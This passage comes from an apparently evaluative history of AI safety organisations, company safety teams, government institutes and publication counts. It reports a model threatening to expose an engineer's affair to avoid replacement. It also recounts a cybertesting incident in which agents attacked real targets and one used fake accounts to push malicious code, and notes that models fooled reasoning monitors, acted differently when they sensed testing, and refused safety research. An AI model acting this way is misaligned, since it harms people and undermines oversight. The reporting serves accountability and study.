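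Omega counted just over $21 million in grants to Redwood and thought the research was underwhelming for that much money. Redwood's website listed six projects, and conferences had accepted two of its papers. Omega thought the best of these was the paper on how a small language model identifies which of two people in a sentence received something, but considered it no more impressive than another interpretability paper by two independent researchers. Thomas replied that Redwood's most important output was causal scrubbing. Omega agreed that this was more original but doubted that it would solve the problem.

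Omega also compared Redwood with Russell's centre at Berkeley, calculating that Redwood had 3.5 times as much money a year, and did not believe that it produced 3.5 times as much. But Redwood's total included the cost of Constellation, a large office it ran for several organisations. By Omega's figures, about $6.6 million of the 2022 grant went to Redwood's own work, or 2.2 times the Berkeley centre's $3 million. Only about half of the centre's researchers worked on extreme risks, however, and counting only them would raise the ratio again. Higher wages also accounted for much of the difference. Redwood paid research engineers $150,000 to $250,000, while an academic researcher nearby might earn $40,000 to $50,000.

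Omega blamed the poor results partly on a lack of senior researchers. Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, and Shlegeris had worked mainly as a programmer and at MIRI. Omega also thought the injury project's failure was predictable, because hundreds of researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to protect image recognition systems from deliberate attacks. On one standard test, the best systems still got fewer than half the pictures right after changes that people could barely see.

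Thomas answered that Redwood had read this research and consulted experts before starting. Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood and so was not a neutral judge, thought the problem was well chosen. People had warned him that some of his most successful projects would fail, and a critic can make any failure look obvious afterwards. He thought Redwood's mistake was spending several months on follow-up work that it should have abandoned after one or two, and that it did so partly because it did not know the existing research well enough. He also rated Shlegeris as highly as a research scientist at a top university, which led some of Omega's members to revise their opinion of Shlegeris.

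The complaints about management were harder to check because most came from private conversations. Omega reported that about ten people had left, that some job trials had lasted for months, and that Redwood had dismissed people whose work suffered after personal difficulties. One person commented that an automated email had ended their short contract and that several staff had not replied to their questions. After talking to Shlegeris, this person attributed the experience to poor communication. A commenter under *Critiques of Redwood Research*, who had spoken to current and former staff, thought Omega had identified real problems but found it hard to say what Redwood should do about them.

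Thomas conceded the main point, saying he thought Redwood's biggest mistake was growing too fast, before it knew what kind of research it wanted to produce. Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, both of Open Philanthropy, had warned him about this more than once. One reader noticed that he did not respond to the criticisms about senior staff, communication with other researchers or conflicts of interest. Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board while helping to run Open Philanthropy, its main funder, and some of Redwood's leaders had personal relationships with Open Philanthropy staff. Another reader pointed out that responsible funders often take board seats, which is a fair answer about Karnofsky's seat but does not address the relationships.

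Omega estimated that Redwood could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years, but its own operations had received about $14 million. One reader doubted that the difference would have helped anybody else, because Open Philanthropy had more money than it knew how to spend. Steinhardt replied that Redwood had also taken up grantmakers' time, which was scarcer. If so, the main harm of a large grant to a group the grantmakers knew well may have been that they never assessed some unfamiliar groups.

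### Omega on Conjecture

The critique of Conjecture followed in June 2023 and was much harsher. Omega thought that all of Conjecture's public research combined would not make one good workshop paper, a lower standard than a main conference paper. Conjecture's posts did not state their assumptions or levels of confidence clearly, and seemed to cherry-pick evidence. Its leaders had little research experience, and it had hired at least 22 people before finding a promising direction. Omega recommended that donors not fund Conjecture until it dealt with these problems, and that researchers work almost anywhere else in the field.

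Omega also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness, partly on public evidence. As an undergraduate in 2019, he had announced that he had reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2, then admitted that errors in his tests had made his version look much better than it was. Omega's more serious claim, based on unnamed sources, was that Conjecture talked mostly about products to investors and mostly about safety to effective altruists. One reader had heard something different from Conjecture's own staff, but neither Omega nor the reader could produce their sources.

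Conjecture's leaders called Omega's critique a "hit piece" and refused to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak and said they had already admitted this publicly. They accused Omega of using confidential discussions with the FTX fund, but Omega replied that more than 90% of the critique came from public information and its own impressions. Conjecture's leaders also thought some of the hostility came from a disagreement about strategy, because Conjecture opposed the companies building superintelligence and many people in the Bay Area had supported those companies. That disagreement may explain some of the private criticism, but it is not a defence of the research.

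Omega revised some of its text in response, making the tone more neutral and accepting that Conjecture might suit a few people who liked cognitive emulation and could work without much guidance.

Some readers objected to the anonymity itself. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepted that whistleblowers may need it, but argued that people generally have a right to face their accuser and that anonymous criticism is easy to abuse. Others wanted more anonymous criticism after the collapse of FTX, which had embarrassed a community that asked too few questions. In a comment on *Omega's Shortform*, one reader who strongly disagreed with both of Omega's critiques still offered to help with the next. Anonymity did little harm to the case against Redwood, because anyone could look up Redwood's grants and papers and Thomas confirmed the central complaint, but it weakened the case against Leahy, which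 depended much more on trusting Omega's sources.

### How the judgements look in 2026

Omega's criticism of Redwood's first two years was largely right. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are now at least as critical of Redwood's interpretability work as Omega was. Omega had complained that Redwood brought in 30 to 50 junior people to do interpretability research that it was about to drop. Greenblatt recalls that he and Shlegeris were already losing faith in interpretability before the programme started.

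But Redwood's later success does not fit Omega's diagnosis very well. Its work on AI control came from Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who were not the kind of senior machine learning researchers Omega wanted in charge. According to Redwood Research, AI companies and other researchers have built on it, and a major conference selected the first paper for a talk. Redwood may have benefited from other parts of Omega's advice, since by then it had a smaller team and was publishing for a wider audience. It is less clear how much Redwood's survival matters. If its leaders had gone to AI companies, they might have done similar research there, with better access to models and less freedom to criticise.

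Conjecture's record is almost the reverse. Omega was sceptical of cognitive emulation, and no leading AI company is known to have adopted it. But one of the preliminary posts from Conjecture's first year was influential. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey and two colleagues reported early results with sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that separate a model's tangled internal activity into many distinct features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anthropic published a much more thorough study of sparse autoencoders in October 2023, and for a while the method was probably the most popular tool in interpretability.

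The reader who defended Conjecture in June 2023 had already said that this work was changing what independent researchers chose to study. Conjecture deserves only part of the credit, since the underlying mathematics was decades old and Anthropic was working towards the same idea. By the time Omega wrote its critique, Sharkey had also left the company, after it changed its agenda. It is also uncertain how much the method will help. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after simpler methods did better at a practical task.

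### Papers, people or rare successes

The reader mainly objected to both critiques on the grounds that these groups were looking for a few big discoveries. Most such attempts fail, so a critic who looks after a year or two will usually find nothing impressive. The reader suggested judging how a group works instead, and thought Conjecture had responded sensibly to its early disappointments by trying more ideas more quickly. Omega also liked ambitious research, but asked how anyone could evaluate an organisation if not by its output.

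Omega made an exception for people with a strong record. It was willing to wait for results from the Alignment Research Center because Christiano had already helped to invent learning from human feedback and the centre's theory team had only three people. This is reasonable, but a strong record is only a rough guide to future results. The centre's theorists had not solved their original problem when Christiano left, and its most widely used work came from the testing team that became METR. A funder who looked only at past achievements would probably have overlooked Greenblatt at Redwood.

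An early lack of success is weak evidence that a group is poor. Suppose a good young group has a 20% chance of an important result in its first two years and a poor one has a 5% chance. If a donor at first thinks a group is equally likely to be good or poor, two years without such a result should lower the chance that it is good only from 50% to about 46%.

This is a reason to give researchers time, but it doesn't justify giving them $10 million at once. Ambitious research can begin with three people, and a group that has hired 20 may find it harder to admit that its idea is wrong. Omega suggested smaller grants at first, with more money once a group has produced results. Redwood's experience supports this, since Thomas himself blamed its early growth for many of its troubles. However, frequent reviews can push researchers towards low-risk projects that produce a paper before the next funding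 decision.

A funder can also ask how quickly a group recognises that a project has failed, and whether it tells anyone. Redwood was candid in correcting its account of the injury project, but spent too long on some of the work that followed. Failure is easier to judge if a group says beforehand what would count as success. FAR.AI aims to achieve three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028. Unless it explains what would qualify, its supporters and critics may well disagree about whether it has made any.

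## Safety research inside AI companies and government institutes, 2015 to 2026

In 2023 Shlegeris and Greenblatt considered closing Redwood and going to work for an AI company. Many safety researchers had already joined AI companies, because the companies had the best models and the computing power to study them. In the same year Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test those models.

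### From OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its donors committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny part in the next few years. They included Peter Thiel, an early supporter of the Singularity Institute. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was one of its advisers. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) argued that it could concentrate on benefiting people because it did not need to earn a return. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI acknowledged in the statement that human-level AI could do great damage, but did not mention safety research.

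In 2017 OpenAI's staff worked with DeepMind on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the paper behind the training method that companies later adopted. Collecting 5,000 human judgements took about five hours, which would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. A university could easily have afforded that, but experiments on the largest later models needed computing power that very few organisations outside the companies could buy.

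OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise that kind of money. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research and one of the advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI, left at the end of 2020. He and his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy at OpenAI, founded Anthropic the next year. At least nine colleagues joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Built In's *Anthropic* attributes the split to concern that OpenAI was not committed enough to safety.

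Anthropic, founded in 2021, called itself a safety and research company and planned to build large models so that it could make them easier to understand and steer. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. All three also pay for independent safety research through their foundations and funds. A nonprofit that criticises Anthropic may therefore be criticising an investment of its own donors, although this does not show that the donors favour Anthropic when they make grants.

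### What OpenAI promised the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work on "superalignment", which meant getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had once worked at FHI, led it. They thought existing methods would fail because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people recognising good behaviour, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand.

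OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the team's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it on a large scale with huge amounts of computing power. To train the first one, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught the worst of them.

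OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself four years, and Jan Leike named mid-2027 as the deadline in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI said the team would succeed if its evidence and arguments convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. This standard was loose, but it let people outside the company judge the result.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because if OpenAI doubled its computing power every year, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be only 1.25% of what it had four years later. The promise also had no timetable. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that one person familiar with the team said nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and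 most of the total in the fourth.

### Can a weak model teach a strong one?

The team released its first paper in December 2023. People cannot yet practise supervising a machine smarter than themselves, so the researchers used a small model to supervise a large one. The small model labelled a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. They wanted to know whether the large model would copy the mistakes or learn the intended task.

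*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) measures the result by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

The strong ceiling is the large model's score when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the large model trained on correct labels gets 80%. The large model has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

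When researchers trained GPT-4 using a teacher model about as capable as GPT-2, it performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It did this well only when they changed the training to encourage confidence in its own answers, even where those differed from the teacher's. The method did not work on the human preference data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, which was much closer to the practical problem.

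OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) acknowledged that its comparison with superhuman AI was also imperfect. GPT-4 had already seen the tasks done well in the human writing it was trained on, so the small model's labels only had to bring out that knowledge. A superhuman model would have no superhuman examples to learn from. According to the paper, it might also imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated the small model's.

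Other researchers took up the idea quickly. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) lists 11 later studies that tried to explain the effect, extended it to images or used it to improve language models. These studies are good evidence of uptake among academics, but they show little about whether the method would control a dangerous system. The paper also raises the concern that a strong model might behave well where its weak teacher can check and badly elsewhere.

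The team also funded people outside the company through OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered $10 million in partnership with Schmidt. Laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for computing and other research costs. Applicants needed no previous experience in alignment.

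### Why the team lasted ten months

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of each other. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. It planned to make their work part of its broader research (Goldman, 2024).

Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, repeatedly turned down the team's requests. After resigning, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

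Office politics seems to have made this worse. Sutskever voted in November 2023 to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did not return to work after Altman got his job back, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, OpenAI's leaders gave the team low priority even while Sutskever was there to defend it, and the quarrel explains only part of the failure.

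OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, thanked Leike in public and said they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. By Kahn's account, this meant putting more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make much more powerful ones safe. That choice is defensible, and Karnofsky would have recognised the argument for it in 2012, but it departed from what OpenAI had announced ten months earlier. On the loosest reading of its promise, OpenAI still had three years to keep it, but that no longer mattered once the team was disbanded.

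Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because departing employees had to sign an agreement that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that he would change it. Such agreements make it harder to judge a company's safety work from what its former staff say. At OpenAI, those with the most serious criticisms had a strong financial reason to keep quiet before May 2024.

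The team's publications showed no sign of trouble either. Its paper came out within six months and attracted a lot of attention, though by these accounts managers were refusing the team's requests for computing power at the time. By August 2024 at least four of the paper's eight main authors had left OpenAI, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the departures. Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar work. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has published almost nothing.

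### What company teams produce in 2026

Company teams still write conference papers, but they publish much of their work directly on their companies' websites. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a post on the blog of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, suggests problems for outside researchers to work on. The team aims to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control. It expects AI to have transformed the world by the time its research matters most, so it has to guess which of today's experiments will still be relevant.

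A system card is the safety report that a company issues with a new model. It describes the company's tests, outside testers' findings and the safeguards the company added. Anthropic's 120-page card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes a fictional scenario in which the model learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The card also discloses that Apollo Research, an independent testing group in London, had advised against releasing an early version of the model. An outside group could hardly have published either finding at that point without Anthropic's agreement.

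The developer writes the model card, chooses most of the tests and has usually decided when to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a card for it only some weeks later. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law makes it harder to omit the report, but the report is still not independent.

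Companies also investigate their own accidents. Anthropic's models had already deceived people on the internet before the British incident described below, and the company published an analysis. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) draws on one of the company's most useful admissions in that analysis. A model sometimes produces bad arguments that its actions are harmless, and these can mislead a monitoring program that reads its reasoning. Anthropic's own monitor would therefore probably have missed the model's behaviour in the earlier incident.

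Companies and outside groups now do some research together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, has four authors from Apollo and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. It concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. RL can make a trait more common without anybody intending it. For example, a model will learn to flatter if flattering answers get higher scores.

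The paper introduces a mathematical framework, trait selection decomposition, for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use these measurements to compare explanations they had mostly argued about in words, and to try to remove the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. The paper also reports tests of the framework on several models and training methods.

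A disclaimer attributes the wider research agenda to the Apollo authors alone and says it does not necessarily reflect the views of the other authors or their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic staff could therefore contribute to the mathematics without committing their companies to Apollo's view of why it matters. This probably makes such collaborations easier, but it also makes a company's name on a paper weak evidence that the company will act on it. Apollo has also announced a pilot with OpenAI that is meant to lead to evaluators working inside the company.

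### Britain's institute and its new name

The British government created the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. It could hire quickly and pay well by civil service standards. According to an early description on its website, AISI had just over 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, several times what METR or Redwood could spend.

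By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models, some before release, using access that companies gave voluntarily. Its testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, but this became harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get dangerous biological information rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. This suggests that at least one developer had improved its safeguards, perhaps with help from AISI's earlier findings. AISI also wrote Inspect, free model-testing software that companies and nonprofits use.

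AISI studied whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants and found no confirmed cases. However, two Claude models often refused to help with the research, which might hinder a safety team that relies on them.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It said AISI would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and child abuse. Adam Beaumont, who later became AISI's director, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ.

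AISI's research on loss of control grew despite its new name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million grant programme with partners that included Anthropic, Amazon and Schmidt Sciences. Some of the work it funds is quite theoretical. AISI's *Learning Theory*, for example, is about how training shapes a model's behaviour in situations it has not met before. AISI's publications in one week of October 2026 included two studies of biological risks and one of misaligned behaviour. The main loss was research on social harms, which other public bodies and universities can do more easily than they can test an unreleased model.

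### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute opened at about the same time within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Congress gave it $10 million for 2024, a small fraction of the British budget. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, and by the end of the year it and AISI had jointly tested one model from each company.

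The director of the US AI Safety Institute left soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would be AI companies' main government contact for voluntary testing, concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess AI systems from rival countries. It would also resist foreign rules that it considered burdensome to American companies.

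This changed the work more than the British renaming did. In September 2025 the center published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The models did worse than American ones on most tests, and agents built on them were much easier to trick into following malicious instructions. These results are useful to anyone choosing a model, but the center also has the job of promoting American AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It would be more persuasive if it published equally detailed criticism of American models. The center has no grant programme comparable to the Alignment Project.

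### A failure that AISI published

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cybersecurity test had targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, found that this had happened in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later concluded that it had caused no real-world harm.

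Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Models from other companies did so in one of their 79 runs. In the worst of the nine, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

AISI had set the task up incorrectly, leaving no apparent solution, and it accepted that this had pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed the instruction. AISI had also deliberately left internet access on and some safeguards off.

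AISI's longer investigation, published on 23 October, is about the models. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. In simulated repeats of the incident, it often kept attacking in situations where, when asked separately, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same inconsistency in six of the seven models for which they report this comparison. They recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model has concluded it is in a simulation.

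Both organisations had a reason to protect themselves, AISI by blaming the model and Anthropic by blaming the test. To limit this, they agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete records, while a larger group saw redacted versions. Each published its own analysis, and AISI arranged to share the records with METR for an independent review.

The two analyses agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that they differ over why newer Claude models did better. One explanation is better training. The other, which AISI thought might account for part of the improvement, is that newer models more often recognise when their alignment is being tested. If so, they might behave worse when they don't think they are being tested. This second explanation is less flattering to Anthropic,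 and readers might have heard much less about it if the company had investigated alone.

AISI's disclosure is more useful than MIRI's 2020 announcement that its secret research had largely failed, because other testers can check their own systems for the same faults. AISI (2026) also describes further work on isolating and monitoring models during tests. Disclosure was easier for AISI because it could publish most of what it had learned without showing anybody how to build more powerful AI. An attack on people outside the institute would also have been hard to keep quiet.

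### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September with a public warning about extinction. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) agreed with much of Coxon's warning. He wrote that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. He argued that the public could not demand restraint, because a company might lose control of its AI without anyone outside knowing. He wanted companies to report accidents and near misses and to submit to independent assessment.

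On 8 October Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. He acknowledged that they had far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that their work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried only to make their own part of it safe. Bengio admitted that he had made a similar mistake by ignoring the dangers of his research because he loved it.

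Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he had founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter presented it as an alternative. Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but the leading companies spend far more. Critics doubt that LawZero's approach would be as safe in practice as Bengio hopes, and worry that it will arrive too late to matter.

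Safety researchers have good reasons to stay at AI companies. They can study a model before its release and change how the company trains it. People who worked at the companies spread the safety methods that have reached the most users, such as learning from human feedback. Internal tests can also stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. An outside critic could have objected only after learning that the model existed. However, OpenAI set those standards and could have lowered them.

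Safety researchers who join a company for its resources may not get them. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team worked close to the best models but could not get enough computing power for their more ambitious ideas. Their departures are the closest thing so far to a test of Bengio's advice. The resulting publicity led OpenAI to release former employees from the agreements that had kept them quiet, but it did not noticeably slow the company, which released its next major kind of model, o1, four months later. If many more people left, the effect might be greater, especially if the company could not replace them.

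Benton's reason for leaving depends less on that, because METR can do useful work even if no company slows down, provided the companies let it see enough and publish what it finds. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study show that METR cannot count on publishing everything. Outside assessors need people inside the companies who will argue for giving them access, and there will be fewer such people if everyone who shares Benton's concerns leaves.

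## Counting publications and organisations across the field, 2020 to 2026

A donor can read a year's papers from one small nonprofit, as Larks did, but nobody can read everything that companies, universities and institutes now publish on AI safety. Bibliometrics, which measures research by counting publications, authors and citations, can cover thousands of papers with little effort, and other people can repeat the counts. But researchers' figures for the size of the field, over overlapping periods of about five years, range from a few hundred papers to about 45,000, mainly because they disagreed about what to count.

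### How researchers make a count

Researchers who count AI safety publications start by choosing their sources. Conference papers are easy to collect and have been peer reviewed, but much AI safety research appears only as preprints, forum posts or pages on company websites. To decide which papers are about safety, researchers usually search titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment" and "robustness", then ask people or an AI model to remove irrelevant results. They also remove duplicates, because the same work may appear first as a preprint and later as a conference paper. Finally, they assign each paper to institutions and may look up how often other papers cite it.

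Suppose nine researchers at Berkeley and one at a nonprofit write a paper together. Whole counting credits each organisation with one paper. Fractional counting divides the credit either by author, which gives Berkeley 0.9 of a paper and the nonprofit 0.1, or by organisation, which gives each half. All three methods are defensible, but the nonprofit gets ten times as much credit under whole counting as it does when credit is divided by author.

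### The early counts

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three academic databases for work published from 1985 to 2019. They covered 11 subjects, including value alignment, fairness and privacy, and adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found rapid growth in publications after 2015, led by interpretability, and almost no work on AI policy before 2018.

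A 90% success rate means that few irrelevant papers got in, but it doesn't measure how many relevant ones the search missed. The definition was also very broad. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and popular keywords included "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems". Few of those papers probably had much to do with the dangers that worried MIRI or FHI. Juric and colleagues acknowledged that a lot of interesting safety research appeared only as preprints or blog posts, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work.

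Late in 2020 two people released a database, built as a side project, with a much narrower rule for inclusion. It covered research on transformative AI, roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A paper had to be motivated by the problem of making such AI turn out well, and had to contribute to solving it. The pair left out papers that somebody would probably have written anyway. For 2016 to 2020 they tried to find every formal paper from 17 organisations that worked at least partly on this problem, and found about 360.

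This rule resembles the question Larks asked about each paper, but it is hard to apply because papers often don't state their motives. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt noticed that the database included a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks with co-authors at DeepMind but omitted another that Hendrycks led that year without them. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the list for 2019. Steinhardt worried that the compilers were using an organisation's name to guess motives. One of them replied that a consistent rule would probably exclude many of the DeepMind papers too, and admitted that they lacked the expertise to identify the most important work.

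The choice of sources even determined whether the field seemed to be growing.

| Technical safety research in the 2020 database | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers from anyone | 92 | 82 |
| With blog posts and other web pages included | 125 | 161 |

Output fell by almost a third on the first line and rose by more than a quarter on the last. The compilers could not explain the fall, which might have been due to the pandemic, a move towards blogging, or organisations not yet having told them about their newest papers. They also dated each paper by its formal publication, so one that had been online since 2017 counted as new in 2020.

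Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, added newer work to this database by hand and got a similar result. Their list had 707 preprints from arXiv, the website where most machine learning researchers post their papers, and the yearly number dropped steeply after 2019. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a more selective companion to LessWrong, kept increasing. They suspected they had missed recent preprints, so they trained a program to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's whole AI section. It found another 4,621 papers, and the drop disappeared once these were included.

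The drop was probably a mistake, but the corrected figures are not very reliable either. Given one alignment paper and one that alignment researchers had merely cited, the program would score the alignment paper higher only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the 4,621 papers may therefore have been ordinary AI research. The AI section was also growing quickly, so a program that wrongly accepted the same share of papers every year would have counted more papers each year even if safety research had not grown.

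Kirchner and colleagues also collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. Theoretical work tended to appear there, while experimental work went to arXiv. In the group of writings on the foundations of alignment, FHI's Stuart Armstrong had 154 items and two MIRI researchers had 95 and 94. A count of formal papers would leave out most of this work, but if a post counts as much as a paper, three prolific writers look as productive as a large laboratory.

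### Georgetown's 45,000 articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counts research across all of AI. Its *How we define AI safety* explains that the observatory found no journal or standard category that defined AI safety, so it wrote its own definition and had staff test it on real articles. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the researchers chose a broad definition that went beyond existential risk. The observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles under this definition from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The observatory calls these figures estimates because the AI model that sorts the articles sometimes includes ones that don't belong.

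Successive editions of the count are hard to compare. *The state of global AI safety research*, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory in April 2024, reported that 40% of safety articles had at least one American author. The share was 30% in the next edition and 21% in the table in the observatory's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024. The same table shows American research growing by 66% over the period. In the edition with the 30% share, which counted 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, about 13,500 were American, but the newer table lists only 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024, a much busier year, should have raised the number. The observatory must have changed its data or how it classifies them, so the falling percentages do not show a real trend.

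### Sharing credit between companies and universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They then used a keyword search and an AI model to select 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", which included bias, privacy and policy as well as alignment. They used fractional counting by author, so a paper with two OpenAI researchers among its four authors gave OpenAI half a paper and half the citations.

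| Papers on generative AI | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability, whole counting | 795 | 383 |
| Safety and reliability, fractional counting | 438 | 255 |
| Everything else, fractional counting | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| Total, fractional counting | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Share on safety and reliability | 12% | 17% |

The universities produced 2.1 safety papers for every one from the companies under whole counting, and 1.7 under fractional counting. Fractional counting reduced the universities' total by 45%, compared with a third for the companies, because more of the universities' co-authors worked at organisations outside the study.

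The shares in the last row should be calculated from the totals of 3,578 and 1,527 that Strauss and colleagues give elsewhere. They label the figures of 3,140 and 1,272 "all generative AI", but these must leave out the safety papers, because adding those papers gives exactly the larger totals. Dividing by the smaller figures overstates the shares, at 14% and 20%.

The companies' higher share counts only published papers, so it does not show that they put more of their effort into safety. Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep ideas from competitors. Suppose a company writes 20 safety papers and 80 others. If it withholds half of the others, its safety share rises from 20% to 33% even though it has done no more safety research.

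Strauss and colleagues also gave each author only one affiliation and chose one of their 11 institutions whenever they could, so a researcher with posts at Berkeley and a nonprofit counted entirely for Berkeley. The 11 included no nonprofits that specialise in safety, so a donor can't use the study to compare MIRI, Redwood and METR. The study left out the companies' system cards as well.

Counts like this one are more useful for finding neglected subjects. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on how AI systems influence people's behaviour, for example by flattery or persuasion, and found the equivalent of six from the companies. Even if their keywords missed four out of five such papers, the true number would be about 30 out of 1,527.

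### Safety and ethics as separate fields

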